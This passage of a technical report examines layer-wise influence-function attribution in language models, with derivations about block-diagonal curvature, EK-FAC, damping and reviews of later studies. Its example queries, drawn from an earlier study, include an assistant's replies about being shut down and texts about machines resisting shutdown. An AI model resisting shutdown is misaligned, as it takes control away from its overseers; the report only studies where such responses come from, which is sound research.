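The paperclips query fits less well with the idea that middle layers carry themes. For the small model, the text the researchers print for this query is the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. They say the small model's top texts for role-play queries generally shared words with the query but were largely unrelated in meaning. Yet they also report that most of these queries had high influence in the middle layers. Texts that matched a query only in wording could therefore still influence the small model mainly through its middle layers, so high influence there is weak evidence that a model has learned something abstract.

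The link between depth and abstraction may appear only as models grow. The study can't settle this because it includes no layer profiles for the models with 6.4 and 22 billion parameters.

### Translated queries and model size

The same paper contains a well-known result about languages that is easy to confuse with the layer finding. Grosse and colleagues took the English queries about shutting down an assistant and the composition of water, and found the ten English texts with the highest scores for each query in each model. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English texts influenced the translated versions.

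In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. In a later talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said that in the largest model it was as strong across languages as within English. This is striking because the researchers chose the ten texts for their high scores on the English query, which slightly favours English in the comparison.

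This experiment compared models of different sizes, and the researchers didn't divide its scores by layer. It shows that a larger model can apply what it learned from an English text to a Korean answer, but the influence could have passed through any of the layers. Even combined with the layer study, it doesn't show that the middle layers share concepts across languages. Support for that claim has to come from interpretability work on features that respond to the same concept in several languages.

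The paper's only multilingual evidence about layers comes from its translation queries. In one of them, the prompt is an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog and the completion is its Mandarin translation. Most of the top 100 texts consisted of English sentences followed by Mandarin translations, so they were examples of the same task, in the same two languages and the same order. Their middle-layer profile is weak evidence about how an English text with no Korean in it could affect a Korean answer, which is a different kind of influence.

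### Word order as a guess about depth

Swapping the two languages in the influential translation texts usually reduced their scores by a factor of ten or more. In the printed example, the score fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but that was close to the 0.020 that the Mandarin text received by itself.

Word order had the same effect with invented facts. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Training texts that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, even when the wording changed. Texts with the name first had much less influence, all of it from the string "Zorald Pfaff", and deleting the office from them made no difference.

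Grosse and colleagues offered an explanation based on layers. A model processes the words it has already read from the bottom of the network upwards, and it forms its detailed predictions near the top. When the name comes first in a training text, the update to its representation falls in the lower layers. That update does not directly change the upper layers, which the model needs to predict the name. This account fits the upper-layer profiles for simple facts.

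The researchers tested the effect of word order but not the explanation for it, because their word-order results are total scores, not split by layer. A direct test would compare the two orders in each group of layers and check whether the reversed text loses its influence mainly in the upper layers. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse says that another team later fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts stated in one order and found that it had learned essentially nothing about the other order. That experiment confirms the prediction about behaviour but does not show where in the network the failure arises.

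### Weaknesses of the design

The study profiled only sixteen queries across five types, or about three per type. Its evidence about what each third of the network responds to is a general statement and two worked examples. The researchers chose many of the queries because the responses were interesting, which suits exploration but makes it hard to estimate how often the pattern holds.

Grosse and colleagues also judged abstraction by reading the texts. A reader who knows that a text came from the middle layers may look harder for a theme in it, and the researchers don't mention any blind comparison. They hired crowdworkers to describe the top texts for seven queries, but the workers compared model sizes, not groups of layers. For a different purpose, the researchers counted how many of the top 50 texts for the inflation query contained its keywords. The same count for each third of the network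 would have helped quantify the main claim.

Reading the high-scoring texts has another problem, which Sindlinger and colleagues raise about influence studies in general. A text may score highly because it shares some other feature with the query, one that tends to occur alongside the feature a reader notices. An article on AI risk shares a theme with the "superintelligent" query, but also vocabulary, a formal style and probably a typical sentence structure. To separate such features, Sindlinger and colleagues train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that have a chosen property. They then check whether influence scores identify those sentences for queries that depend on the property. Nobody seems to have applied such a test to individual groups of layers.

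The layer study covered only texts that had already scored highly over the whole network. The top 500 texts make up 0.005% of a scan of 10 million, and the 10,000 texts that the researchers re-ranked make up 0.1%. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query, so at least 48% came from texts ranked far below those in the profiles. Those lower-ranked texts may have their influence in other layers. The effects of single texts are also small. The top inflation text's score of 0.055 means that adding a second copy of it would raise the completion's probability by about 6%, and the profile divides that change among the layers.

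The profiles also leave out attention weights. This limitation matters most for tasks such as translation, because attention heads have to bring information from the English sentence to the positions where the model writes Mandarin.

Grosse and colleagues also computed all the scores on pretrained models. The assistant whose replies appear in the role-play queries had been fine-tuned, and it was larger than any of the four models in the study. The researchers say their scores concern how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, before fine-tuning. The profile of the paperclips query doesn't show which layers fine-tuning changed, or why the assistant gave that answer instead of a harmless one.

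### Later studies of open models

No one appears to have replicated these layer profiles on an openly available model as of December 2026, although one of the many papers that use EK-FAC could include a replication in its appendix. Several later studies used similar methods.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the training sentences from which a model learns grammar. They trained five small models, each with eight layers and 67 million weights, and computed EK-FAC scores from the attention and MLP weights of every layer. Their queries measured the models' preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, such as "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her" over the same sentence ending in "herself". The calculation produced a term for each layer, but the paper reports only the totals.

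A layer profile would have been especially useful here, because Dai and colleagues measured wording and structure separately. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. On a standard word-matching score, these sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the queries as random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. But they met the structural conditions for the phenomenon, such as having a clause of the right type, at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. Removing them and retraining the models lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing the random sentences did.

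Influence through something other than shared words therefore exists in a model less than a tenth the size of the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied. The two studies' results may differ partly because Dai and colleagues averaged each query over several hundred sentence pairs, so the words of any one pair counted for little. Whether this structural influence lies in the middle layers is still unknown, but Dai and colleagues could check using their existing scores.

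Repeating the original scans on an open model is also difficult. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reran one of the original queries, in which a person asks an assistant about its objective function, on Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights. Neither EK-FAC nor the paper's own method gave good results. The paper lists the small model and the small pool of 400 training texts as possible reasons, and adds that repeated EK-FAC runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The original researchers had estimated that most queries needed a scan of about 5 million texts, so a layer profile based on the top texts out of 400 would have little value.

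In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) closely followed the original method, using EK-FAC on MLP weights only, and applied it to fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They divided influence by training example, sentence and token. The most influential tokens were natural-language logical connectors for mathematical reasoning and syntax markers for code. Code examples also had considerable influence on mathematical reasoning, as did math examples on code. The earlier study placed abstract connections of this kind in the middle layers, so these models would be natural candidates for a layer profile.

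*Concept Influence* (2026) computed EK-FAC scores for fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models and tried skipping layers to save compute. Scores from only every fifth or sixth layer had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from all layers in almost all settings, but the correlation dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 for medical data and a set of school mathematics problems. This suggests that neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so nine groups probably give a profile enough detail. Layers at different depths could still respond to different things, because every fifth layer includes some from the bottom, middle and top.

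*Concept Influence* also found that attention layers performed about as well as MLP layers while needing much less memory. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) argues that the middle attention layers are the best for estimating influence. The original study's focus on MLP weights may therefore have done little harm to its ranking of texts, but influence could still be distributed quite differently across the layers' attention weights. *ExPLAIND* (2025), which divides influence in another way, found that MLP updates dominated early in EuroLLM's pretraining and that attention layers contributed more later.

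*LayerIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) computed influence one layer at a time on two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. It treated each transformer block, including its attention and MLP weights, as one layer. For each layer, it calculated the influence of every training example on a task's validation loss and added up the positive values. The same model had different layer totals on different tasks, which agrees with the earlier finding that profiles depend on the query. But the totals don't identify which texts contributed to them, so they can't show whether any layer favours themes or wording.

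Grosse and colleagues took high influence in a layer as a sign that the model stores information there that it can generalise. Askari and colleagues instead take high total influence as a sign that the layer is undertrained, reasoning that a well-trained layer should no longer be sensitive to single examples. Yet they also propose pruning layers with low totals more heavily, which would make more sense if those layers mattered less.

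## What a layer's share means in theory

A layer's term in the formula is the influence a training example would have if training could change only that layer. This is narrower than a measure of how much knowledge the layer stores or how much more training it needs. Each layer's term describes a different hypothetical update, so the sum of the terms can differ from the effect of updating all the layers together.

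### One layer free, the others frozen

This meaning follows from the objective behind the PBRF, which penalises changes to the network's weights and to its outputs on the training data. Suppose every layer except layer $\ell$ is fixed, and let $\delta$ be the change in that layer's weights. (This derivation is this report's own, as are the others below that name no source.)

1. For small changes, the objective is $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(G_{\ell\ell}+\lambda I)\,\delta+\epsilon\, r_\ell^\top\delta$, where $G_{\ell\ell}$ is the layer's own block of the Gauss-Newton matrix.
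2. Its minimum is at $\delta=-\epsilon\,(G_{\ell\ell}+\lambda I)^{-1}r_\ell$.
3. The completion's log-probability changes by $-q_\ell^\top\delta$, so its rate of change with $\epsilon$ is $q_\ell^\top(G_{\ell\ell}+\lambda I)^{-1}r_\ell$.

The last expression is the layer's term in the block-diagonal score. Curvature between layers doesn't affect it, because the other layers' parameters are fixed. The term is therefore exact for this thought experiment, as long as $G_{\ell\ell}$ is the true block. K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate the block, so the terms researchers compute with them are estimates.

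Martens and Grosse describe a similar interpretation, which they credit to Heskes. A block-diagonal curvature matrix corresponds to a penalty with one term per layer. Each term measures how far the network's predictions would shift if that layer's weights changed while its inputs kept their old values. The penalty treats the layers independently, as if each had its own copy of the prediction. In a real network the layers share one prediction, so changing one layer affects how much the others can change without disturbing the outputs.

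### The full score as a table

Consider a network with two layers of one weight each, no damping, and

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad q=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The completion is equally sensitive to both weights, but the training example has a gradient only in layer 1. If each layer moves alone, layer 1 contributes $1/2$ and layer 2 contributes nothing. The block-diagonal total is therefore $1/2$. The inverse of the full matrix is

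$$G^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the true score, $q^\top G^{-1}r$, is $1/3$.

The difference arises because layer 2 moves even though its training gradient is zero. The positive link of 1 means that the two weights push the outputs on other training data in the same direction. When layer 1 moves, layer 2 can move the opposite way and undo some of the disturbance to those outputs, so layer 1 moves further than it would alone, by $2/3$ instead of $1/2$ for each unit of $\epsilon$. Layer 2's opposing move of $1/3$ makes the completion less likely.

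The full score has a term $q_i^\top B_{ij}\,r_j$ for each pair of layers. In this example the terms are:

| | Gradient enters at layer 1 | Gradient enters at layer 2 | Sum by movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 moves | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Layer 2 moves | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Sum by entry | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The row sums give the split by the layer whose weights move, which is $(2/3,-1/3)$. The column sums give the split by the layer where the training gradient enters, which is $(1/3,0)$. Both splits add up to the true total. The frozen-others terms are $(1/2,0)$.

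The split by movement is the natural choice for finding where a document changed the model, because it follows the weights as they move in the joint update. It also takes the most computation, because it needs $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}r$ for each training text separately. The usual order of calculation corrects each query's gradient once and gives the split by entry. If the curvature is block-diagonal, the two splits are equal, because every off-diagonal cell of the table is zero.

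If the link between the layers were −1 instead of 1, the true score would be 1, with layer 1 contributing $2/3$ by movement and layer 2 contributing $1/3$. The block-diagonal calculation would still give $(1/2,0)$, even though the two networks' true scores differ by a factor of three.

### How far the sum can miss the joint effect

The frozen-others terms add up to more than the joint effect when different layers can produce much the same change. Suppose two layers each have a curvature of 1, the link between them is 0.9, and every entry of both gradients is 1. The joint effect is $2/1.9$, or about 1.05, but the frozen-others terms add up to 2. Either layer could make nearly the whole change alone, so the sum counts almost the same change twice.

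This overcounting is extreme in very wide networks. *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* (Karakida and Osawa, 2020) proves this for natural gradient descent, a training method that multiplies the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix. The proof assumes squared loss, no damping and a width that tends to infinity. Under the paper's conditions, each layer can correct the outputs on every training example by itself. A step with block-diagonal curvature makes all $L$ layers do this at once, so the outputs change $L$ times as much as they should. Dividing the learning rate by $L$ fixes this, and training can then finish in a single step, as it can with the full matrix. Training closely followed the theory in an experiment with three-layer networks that told handwritten 0s from 7s, with 4,096 units in each hidden layer and 100 training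 images.

Applied to influence scores, the theorem has an odd consequence. If the query is itself a training example, every layer gets the same term. The reason is that, for every layer, multiplying the output sensitivities on both sides of the inverse block gives the same result:

$$J_\ell\, G_{\ell\ell}^{+}\, J_\ell^\top = N I$$

Here $J_\ell$ describes how the outputs on all $N$ training examples change with the layer's weights, and $G_{\ell\ell}^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when the block has directions of zero curvature. The layer profile is then flat whatever the example is about, and the total is $L$ times too large. A flat profile can therefore come from interchangeable layers or from knowledge spread evenly across different layers.

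Large language models are far from this limit. No single layer could fit a whole pretraining corpus, and damping restricts each layer further. Dividing by $L$ also would not correct a score for a query outside the training data. Karakida and Osawa found that the approximate and full methods agree on the training examples but reach different weights, and so make different predictions for new inputs.

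For a text's influence on itself, where $q=r$, the sum of the frozen-others terms can overcount the joint effect by at most a factor of $L$, because the squared output change from moving $L$ layers together is at most $L$ times the sum of their separate squared changes. There is no limit on how far the sum can undercount the joint effect. With a link of −0.9 in the two-layer example above, the joint effect is 20 and the sum is still 2.

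Keeping only some of the links between layers doesn't always help. Karakida and Osawa tried a curvature matrix that kept only the links between adjacent layers. It worked for networks of three or four layers. With five layers, the underlying matrix of links had no inverse, and training diverged as damping approached zero. Martens and Grosse's version for adjacent layers is safer because it imposes this pattern on the inverse rather than on the curvature matrix itself.

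### The case for small links between layers

*Better Hessians Matter* gives a formula for the links that the block-diagonal approximation ignores:

$$G_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}J_i(x_k)^\top H_k\,J_j(x_k)$$

$J_i(x_k)$ describes how changes to layer $i$'s weights change the outputs on example $k$, and $H_k$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The block for two layers is large when both can change the outputs in similar ways, and zero when their effects are unrelated on average. Giving the credit to one layer is most arbitrary when the block is large, because either layer could make the same correction.

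One argument that the links between layers are small comes from wide networks with random weights. In *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks*, Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018) showed that the Fisher information matrix's entries between different layers shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of units per layer. In their setting, this matrix equals the Gauss-Newton curvature matrix.

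They also warn that the block-diagonal inverse can be a poor approximation even when the entries linking layers are small, because a large matrix has so many of them. Suppose two layers have 10,000 weights each. Every weight has a curvature of 1 and no links within its layer, and every entry linking the two layers is 0.00009. If the query and training gradients are spread evenly over the weights, with length 1 in each layer, the calculation is the same as for two weights with a link of 0.9. The joint effect is about 1.05 and the block-diagonal sum is 2, so entries more than 10,000 times smaller than those on the diagonal nearly halve the score.

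The theorem gives no special reason to split a network by layer, either. Amari and colleagues found that links between different units in the same layer are also of order $1/\sqrt n$. If small entries were enough to justify dropping the links between layers, they would also justify treating every unit as a separate block.

Another argument relies on language models having many possible outputs. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked why the Hessian of a neural network often looks nearly block-diagonal. They proved that, in a randomly initialised linear classifier, the blocks linking the weights of different output classes shrink relative to the blocks for single classes as the number of classes $C$ grows, with the ratio falling like $1/C$. For networks with one hidden layer, the ratio falls like $1/\sqrt C$ between hidden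 units and like $1/C$ between output classes.

The intuition comes from the softmax function, where the curvature linking classes $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $p_ip_j$ and class $i$'s own curvature is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, with $p_i$ the predicted probability of class $i$. An untrained network gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of about $1/C$, so the ratio of the first curvature to the second is about $1/(C-1)$. A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 32,000 in Llama 2 and 128,000 in DeepSeek-V3, so the ratio would be tiny.

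After training, the probabilities are no longer even. If a model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the link between them is as strong as each token's own curvature. Averaging over many positions will weaken such links, because different tokens compete at different positions, but they are still stronger than the vocabulary size alone would suggest.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems cover only blocks within a layer. For links between layers, Dong and colleagues offer an experiment and an informal explanation. They trained a network with 8 hidden units and 500 classes on synthetic data. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the block linking the two layers started with a striped pattern that faded during training. Their formula for the pattern contains the difference between the correct label and the predicted probability, so the pattern vanishes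 as the fit becomes perfect.

A language model's predictions never match its text perfectly, because text isn't fully predictable. The terms containing this mismatch come from the curvature of the network's input-output function. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits these terms, so the fading pattern is not evidence about the links that matter for these influence scores.

*Better Hessians Matter* describes extending such results to deeper networks as an open problem. The shared residual stream gives some reason to expect strong links in transformers, but researchers have to measure their strength because the theory doesn't determine it.

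### How a middle-layer peak can arise

Even if the links were zero, a layer's term would need interpreting. Like the K-FAC term for a single token position, it multiplies the similarity of two texts' activations $a$ by the similarity of their error signals $g$. Each text's gradient is a sum of products $g a^\top$ over its positions, so without the curvature correction the term for one weight matrix is

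$$\sum_s\sum_t\,(a_s\cdot a'_t)\,(g_s\cdot g'_t)$$

where $s$ and $t$ run over the positions of the query and the training text, and primes mark the training text. Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, give the same product for each layer, without the sum over token pairs.

Suppose two texts share many words and call for similar predictions. Their activations would be most alike near the bottom of the network and their error signals near the top. Here are some invented similarities for one pair of positions:

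| Layers | Activation similarity | Error-signal similarity | Product | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 14% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 57% |
| Upper | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 29% |

The middle layers get the largest share because they are the only layers where activation similarity and error-signal similarity are both reasonably high, although neither is highest there.

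A sceptic could say that this explains away the middle-layer finding. The product of a quantity that falls with depth and one that rises can peak in the middle whether or not anything thematic happens there. The invented texts even share words. The same effect could be why the smallest model in the original layer study had middle-layer profiles even for role-play queries whose top texts mostly matched them only in wording.

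But the similarities in the product are also part of how the model generalises. If a layer represents two texts similarly and needs similar corrections for both, an update for one will also change the prediction for the other. For example, if two texts about machines resisting shutdown share few words but have similar activations and error signals in the middle layers, the model has learned to treat them alike at that depth, and the layer term measures this real property of the trained network.

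The kind of text that ranks highly when only the middle layers are counted is stronger evidence that those layers are thematic than the height of the peak, which could reflect either theme or wording. The product form may also explain why influence in the middle third of the largest model was spread over more tokens. In the lower layers, large products need matching words, which only a few pairs of positions have, while many pairs can be similar in topic.

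Under the product form, a layer can have a large term without storing the relevant knowledge. Two texts can have similar activations in that layer because of what earlier layers computed, and similar error signals because of what later layers will do.

Similarity can't explain every profile. If a training text repeats the query almost exactly, both similarities are close to 1 in every layer, so the shares depend on how large the gradients are in each layer, after any curvature correction. The upper-layer profiles for memorised quotations may therefore mean that the corrected gradients for those passages are larger near the top. To remove the effect of size, an analyst could compute the query's influence on itself and the training text's influence on itself in each layer, then divide the layer's original term by the square root of their product. The result is a cosine that measures only how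 well the two texts' gradients agree.

Yang and colleagues' main experiment shows that an accurate total score is little evidence that its split among layers is right. They replaced every layer's error-signal similarity with that of the last layer and kept the activation similarities. They tested this on GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million weights, by scoring batches of 16 examples at 100 checkpoints. They compared the scores with Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over many orders of adding the examples. The simplified score had an average correlation of 0.96 with the Shapley values, compared with 0.90 for the score that used each layer's own error signals. But a layer's share of the simplified score depends only on its activations. The invented pair above would have shares of 53%, 35% and 12% from bottom to top, so it would no longer peak in the middle layer.

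### Rescaling layers

Because TracIn's split depends on scale, rescaling the weights can move almost all the credit from one layer to another. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $w_1$ and then by a weight $w_2$. Tripling $w_1$ and dividing $w_2$ by 3 leaves every output unchanged, but layer 1's raw term falls to a ninth of its value and layer 2's becomes nine times as large. Two layers that had equal shares would now have about 1% and 99%.

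Transformers allow the same change. Most normalise each position's vector and multiply its entries by trained numbers, called gains, before passing it to the MLP. Tripling the gains and dividing the MLP's first matrix by 3 leaves the model's function unchanged but multiplies that matrix's raw term by 9.

Undamped curvature correction removes the problem. Write a layer's weights as $\theta_\ell=M\theta'_\ell$ for any invertible matrix $M$. The gradients become $M^\top q_\ell$ and $M^\top r_\ell$, and the curvature block becomes $M^\top G_{\ell\ell}M$. The term is then

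$$q_\ell^\top M\,(M^\top G_{\ell\ell}M)^{-1}M^\top r_\ell = q_\ell^\top G_{\ell\ell}^{-1}r_\ell$$

By the same argument, every cell in the full table of layer pairs stays the same.

Martens and Grosse showed that K-FAC is invariant to any invertible linear change to a layer's inputs or outputs. Swapping the logistic function for the hyperbolic tangent, two common nonlinearities, also makes no difference if the weights change to match. They also showed that an undamped K-FAC update is equivalent to plain gradient descent in a rewritten network, where the activations and error signals in each layer have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations. An undamped K-FAC layer term is therefore a raw gradient product in that standardised network. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't affect EK-FAC either, but some linear mixing of the layer's units can, because it can change the directions along which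 EK-FAC measures curvature.

### Damping and scale

Damping can bring the problem back if the whole network shares one damping value. Suppose a layer's gradients shrink to a third, so its curvature shrinks to a ninth. If damping is proportional to the mean eigenvalue of each layer's block, as in the original layer study, it also shrinks to a ninth and the factors cancel. With one value for the whole network, the damping stays the same, so the layer behaves as if its damping were nine times as strong.

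Here are the shares of two layers before and after tripling $w_1$ and dividing $w_2$ by 3. Both layers start with curvature 1, gradients of 1, and no link between them.

| Score | Shares before | Shares after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw gradient product | 50% and 50% | 1% and 99% |
| Curvature correction, no damping | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Damping of 0.1 times each layer's mean eigenvalue | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
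| One damping value of 0.1 for both layers | 50% and 50% | 35% and 65% |

Damping by the mean eigenvalue keeps the shares unchanged only when the whole layer is rescaled by a single factor. Rescaling one unit inside a layer changes the mean eigenvalue and can still change the layer's term.

Martens and Grosse's own damping rule for K-FAC also uses average eigenvalues, but only to balance the separate damping it adds to the input and output covariances. The ratio of the two averages sets that balance, while the overall strength is still one number for the whole network. Tripling a layer's inputs therefore makes its damping effectively nine times weaker, and the shares change as they do with a single global value. Anyone comparing layer profiles from two programs needs to know which damping rule each one uses.

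### Measuring at a layer and changing a layer's weights

"Influence at layer 20" can mean two things. The layer terms discussed so far measure how training examples affect the model's final output through the weights of one layer. The phrase can also refer to how training examples affect something inside the network, such as an activation at layer 20, through all the weights.

*Concept Influence* replaces the completion's log-probability with the activation of a concept at a chosen layer, $v\cdot a_\ell(x)$, where $a_\ell(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $v$ is a direction associated with a trait such as sycophancy. The gradient of this quantity covers all the weights up to that layer and is zero for the weights above it, because they can't affect the activation. A training example with a high score for a concept at layer 20 might therefore have acted mostly through layer 3, by changing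 how the model processes a particular word.

Such a score can still be split by the layer of the weights. Without curvature, the paper writes it as $v^\top M\,\nabla_{a_\ell}L$, where $L$ is the loss on the training example and $M$ combines how the weights affect the activation for the test input and for the training input. $M$ is a sum over weights, so it divides into one part for each layer up to $\ell$. To save time, the paper then replaces $M$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $v^\top\nabla_{a_\ell}L$. This simplified score no longer includes the sum over weights, so it can't show which layers an update would change, even though it is computed at a particular layer.

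With full curvature, the two meanings differ more. If the researcher measures an activation just after layer 1 in the earlier network with $G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, then $q=(1,0)$. A training example with a gradient only in layer 2 has $r=(0,1)$. Both frozen-others terms are zero, but the true score is $-1/3$, because the training example moves layer 2, layer 1 moves to compensate, and the activation changes. The split by movement assigns all of this influence to layer 1, while the split by entry assigns it all to layer 2.

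## Experiments that change the curvature approximation

Theory doesn't determine how much the curvature between layers matters in a trained network. In a small network, researchers can compute influence scores with and without that curvature and check both sets against retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* reports an experiment of this kind, in which the same scores were computed with five curvature matrices, each simpler than the one before, to measure how each simplification affected their accuracy.

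### Simplifying the curvature in four steps

The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,617 images, each eight pixels by eight. They were multilayer perceptrons with a depth of 1, 4 or 8 layers and between 16 and 128 units per layer. The deepest had only about 3,000 weights, so the researchers could compute its full Hessian. They simplified the matrix in this order:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix.
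2. Set every block that links different layers to zero.
3. Replace each remaining block with its EK-FAC approximation.
4. Remove the eigenvalue correction, which leaves K-FAC.

Only after step 2 does an influence score become a sum of one term per layer.

The researchers judged the scores with the linear data-modelling score (LDS), which measures how well influence scores predict the results of training on part of the data. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks from scratch on each, with different random seeds, for a total of 5,000 training runs per setting. For each test image, the actual result for a half is the average over the 50 networks trained on it, and the predicted result is the sum of the influence scores of the training images in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual results across the 100 halves, averaged over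 test images. It is 1 if the influence scores rank all 100 halves correctly for every test image, and about 0 if they are uninformative.

The researchers also measured how far each approximation was from the Hessian. They multiplied a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian. An exact inverse would give back the original gradient, so they defined the error as the squared distance between the result and the original gradient, divided by the original gradient's squared length. In the earlier example with two weights of curvature 2 and a link of 1, multiplying the gradient $(1,0)$ by the block-diagonal inverse and then by the Hessian gives $(1,0.5)$, an error of 0.25.

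### The cost of dropping links between layers

More accurate curvature generally gave better attribution. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix had the highest LDS, followed by the block-diagonal matrix, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The paper divides the decline from the Hessian to K-FAC among the four steps. The table shows the part due to step 2, which drops the links between layers. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is based only on the decline from the Gauss-Newton matrix to EK-FAC.

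| Depth, width and training | Share of curvature error | Share of drop in LDS | Share of drop from Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer, 16 units, 100 epochs | 6.6% | 8.8% | 21% |
| 4 layers, 16 units, 100 epochs | 9.2% | 25.0% | 68% |
| 8 layers, 16 units, 100 epochs | 12.6% | 26.3% | 46% |
| 8 layers, 16 units, 10 epochs | 6.7% | 13.1% | Over 100% |
| 8 layers, 16 units, 1,000 epochs | 8.3% | 47.0% | 84% |
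| 1 layer, 32 units, 100 epochs | 19.9% | 47.3% | 83% |
| 1 layer, 64 units, 100 epochs | 21.6% | 25.4% | 55% |
| 1 layer, 128 units, 100 epochs | 19.9% | 42.8% | 80% |

The paper prints the LDS shares as negative numbers when comparing depth and training time, but as positive numbers when comparing width. This looks like a change of convention, because the shares add up to 100% in size either way and the paper describes the same ranking of methods throughout. The only real gain came after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when EK-FAC did slightly better than the exact block-diagonal matrix, which is why one figure in the last column is over 100%.

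In all eight settings, removing the links between layers (step 1) accounted for a larger share of the drop in LDS than of the curvature error. The difference was clearest after 10 epochs, when this step caused 3.5% of the error and 72% of the drop. A small error in the curvature matrix can lower LDS substantially because an influence score uses the matrix's inverse only in the directions of two particular gradients.

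The paper's tables support its abstract's claim that K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the error, but not the claim that they cause most of the loss in influence quality. Removing the eigenvalue correction was the largest source of error in six of the eight settings, but it never caused more than 46% of the drop in LDS. Dropping the links between layers lowered LDS the most in three settings.

The last column is more relevant to the layer profiles of large language models, because Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC and treated the Gauss-Newton score as their target. The layer split requires ignoring the links between layers. In six of the eight settings, this accounted for more than half of the drop from Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC, more than approximating the curvature within each layer did.

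### How far the Digits results reach

The researchers conclude that attribution becomes more sensitive to the missing links between layers as networks get deeper. The first three rows of the table fit this conclusion. The researchers also compared the overall size of the blocks linking different layers with that of the whole Gauss-Newton matrix, and found that the ratio rose strongly with depth. This goes against the common expectation that the curvature of a classifier is nearly block-diagonal.

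Results from networks of different widths complicate the trend. When the shallowest network had 32 units instead of 16, 47% of its drop in LDS occurred at step 2, a larger share than for the eight-layer network after the same amount of training. The share fell to 25% with 64 units and rose to 43% with 128. This irregular pattern suggests that noise affects the individual figures, and the researchers acknowledge wide confidence intervals for deep networks and early training.

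The 47% for the eight-layer network after 1,000 epochs is a large share of a small drop, because the five methods performed much more alike by then. Although the links between layers weakened slightly during training, their share of the drop grew, largely because replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 72% of the drop after 10 epochs but only 5% after 1,000.

All these shares also depend on the order of the steps. The researchers removed the links between layers while each layer's own block was still exact. Removing them after switching to a Kronecker approximation might have had a larger or smaller effect.

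The researchers added no damping, because it would have affected the five matrices differently. They instead discarded every direction with an eigenvalue smaller than $10^{-4}$ in absolute value, and didn't test other cut-offs. Damping normally makes the missing links between layers less important, since it enlarges only the diagonal of the matrix. For example, if two layers have curvature 1, a link of 0.9 and gradients of 1, the block-diagonal sum is 90% too high without damping, 82% too high with damping of 0.1, and 45% too high with damping of 1. The experiment may therefore overstate the error from dropping the links in practice, especially along the many directions where a large model's curvature is small compared with the damping.

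The study included no transformers or convolutional networks. A transformer's residual stream and its reuse of weights at every token position could change the strength of the links, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a language model.

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix can change the total score without changing the layer terms. One example is a network that computes $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Except where $w_1x = 0$, the output is linear in each weight separately, so the only second derivative of the output that can be nonzero is the mixed one, taken with respect to both weights. Each layer's own block is therefore the same in both matrices. This doesn't hold for the Digits networks, which used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function. It doesn't hold for most transformers either.

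A drop in LDS means that the omitted terms, in which a gradient in one layer changes the weights of another, contain information about which training examples matter. Treating the block-diagonal terms as a complete account of where an example acted leaves that information out. But the experiment doesn't show how the layer shares would change if the terms were restored. The missing terms might affect all layers about equally or move credit from one end of the network to the other. The researchers could find out by using their matrices, which cover only 3,000 weights, to calculate the full table of layer pairs.

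### Putting the missing curvature back

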